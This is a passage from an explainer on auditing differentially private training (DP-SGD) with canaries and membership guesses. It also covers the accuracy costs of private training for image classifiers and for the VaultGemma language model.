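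The first audits left a large gap. Michel and colleagues recall that in 2019 Jayaraman and Evans found guarantees five to ten times higher than the measured values. Nasr and colleagues nearly closed the gap in 2021 and 2023 by giving the attacker every power the guarantee allows, including choosing the canary's gradient directly. According to Modi and colleagues, audits now come within 30% of the guarantee in a broad range of settings, including some where the auditor has access to only the final model. The accountants' calculations are therefore close to exact for the strongest attackers, so better mathematics will not yield a much lower epsilon for DP-SGD in general.

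Weaker attackers measure a much lower epsilon. Modi and colleagues trained 400 models for each audit with a guaranteed epsilon of 10. The auditor chose an image as the canary and saw only the final model. The table shows the measured epsilon for three kinds of canary.

| Canary | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Image altered until the model misclassifies it | 3.03 | 1.14 |
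| Image built along the direction in which the data varies least | 3.46 | 2.93 |

With the same training, the choice of canary changed the result on the photographs by a factor of six. A low result can therefore mean the auditor chose a weak canary. The strongest canary is unusual in a direction where the rest of the data hardly varies, which fits the earlier finding that much of the evidence about a record is in the faint directions.

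Training hundreds of large networks takes too much compute, but in 2023 Steinke and colleagues showed that one training run can be enough. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains one model and guesses which canaries were in the training data. If delta is zero, each guess has a probability of at most e^epsilon ÷ (1 + e^epsilon) of being right. An auditor who guesses on the 100 clearest cases and gets 90 right can conclude, at 95% confidence, that epsilon is at least about 1.6.

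One-run audits give weak results for models trained with DP-SGD. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the canaries by gradient descent to make them easier to detect. For image classifiers with a guaranteed epsilon of 8, the audit measured an epsilon of about 0.4 with optimised canaries and between 0.12 and 0.15 with randomly chosen images. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries by another method. It measured at most about 1 for a guaranteed epsilon of 10 and close to zero for a guaranteed epsilon of 1, with large differences between runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) instead improves the statistics by adding up the evidence for each canary over the whole training run and using the fact that the total is roughly normally distributed.

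The true epsilon for a given attacker lies between the measured and guaranteed values. Part of the gap can be real protection, since an outsider who sees only the finished model has less evidence than the attacker assumed in the proof. The rest comes from weak canaries, weak attacks or too few models, and the audit cannot separate these causes. An audit is conclusive only when the measured value exceeds the guarantee, which means the proof or the program contains an error.

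Modi and colleagues show that a low measured epsilon could be misleading. They added a filter to DP-SGD that, after each epoch, permanently drops the five records in each class with the largest gradient entries. On the small photographs, the measured epsilon for all three canaries fell to between 0 and 0.07, while the guaranteed epsilon stayed at 10. Accuracy on new data fell by no more than about 1.5 points in 24 of the 25 combinations of data, network and epsilon they tried.

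The guarantee still holds because each record's score depends only on the record and the current model. Suppose one dataset has records with scores of 9, 7 and 3, and another has the same records plus one that scores 8. Dropping the top two leaves a 3 in the first dataset and a 7 and a 3 in the second, so the datasets still differ by one record. But the filter may work mainly by removing canaries, which tend to have large gradients, and Modi and colleagues accept that either the true epsilon is lower or researchers need better tests. The filter would also drop unusual records belonging to real people, and the model may then serve those people less well.

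A better canary can also expose a leak that other tests miss. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) tested Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, after training with clipping and very weak noise (σ = 1/256). The noise was so weak that the model performed as well as one trained without privacy protection. Of the canaries tested, only texts generated by another language model still gave a clear signal of membership, so an auditor using the others might have concluded that this little noise was enough to prevent leaks.

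### What the guarantee costs

The drop in accuracy depends mainly on how hard the task is and how much data there is. The table shows how accurately Modi and colleagues' networks classified new data after ordinary DP-SGD training, without the filter.

| Epsilon | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Shopping records (Purchase) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 74.5% | 52.5% |
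| 4 | 98.4% | 84.1% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 86.9% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 87.1% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 71.4% |

Training without privacy reaches more than 99% accuracy on the photographs. Other researchers reached 79.5% at an epsilon of 8 with a similar network, using larger batches and several altered copies of each image. At an epsilon of 1, the best DP-SGD result cited in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) is 56.4%. That paper's own method reached 83% at the same epsilon, but it protects only the images, not their labels, and in a hospital the label may be the diagnosis.

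Private training is even harder on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs. According to *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), DP-SGD reached 32.4% accuracy at an epsilon of 8 after four days on 32 high-end GPUs, and the best reported result was 39.2%. Ordinary training reaches well over 70%.

Starting from a model pretrained on public data closes much of the gap, because the network then has less to learn from the private data. In the same paper, a network trained on ImageNet without privacy and then fine-tuned with an epsilon of 8 classified 83.6% of the photographs in CIFAR-100 correctly. Mokhtari and colleagues question how well such results apply to sensitive data. ImageNet and CIFAR both contain everyday objects, while few public collections contain images similar to X-rays or retinal scans. They recommend that researchers report results on medical images, both with and without public data.

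Language models also lose accuracy when trained with differential privacy. Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, was the largest open-weight model trained entirely this way when *VaultGemma* (2025) appeared. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared it with Gemma 3 of the same size by having both write about various topics and measuring the share of their claims that were correct. On AI topics, an average of 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52% of Gemma 3's. On science topics, the averages were 40% and 50%, and VaultGemma did no better than the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, which scored 39%. Some of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from the training data, because VaultGemma used the mixture of texts developed for Gemma 2.
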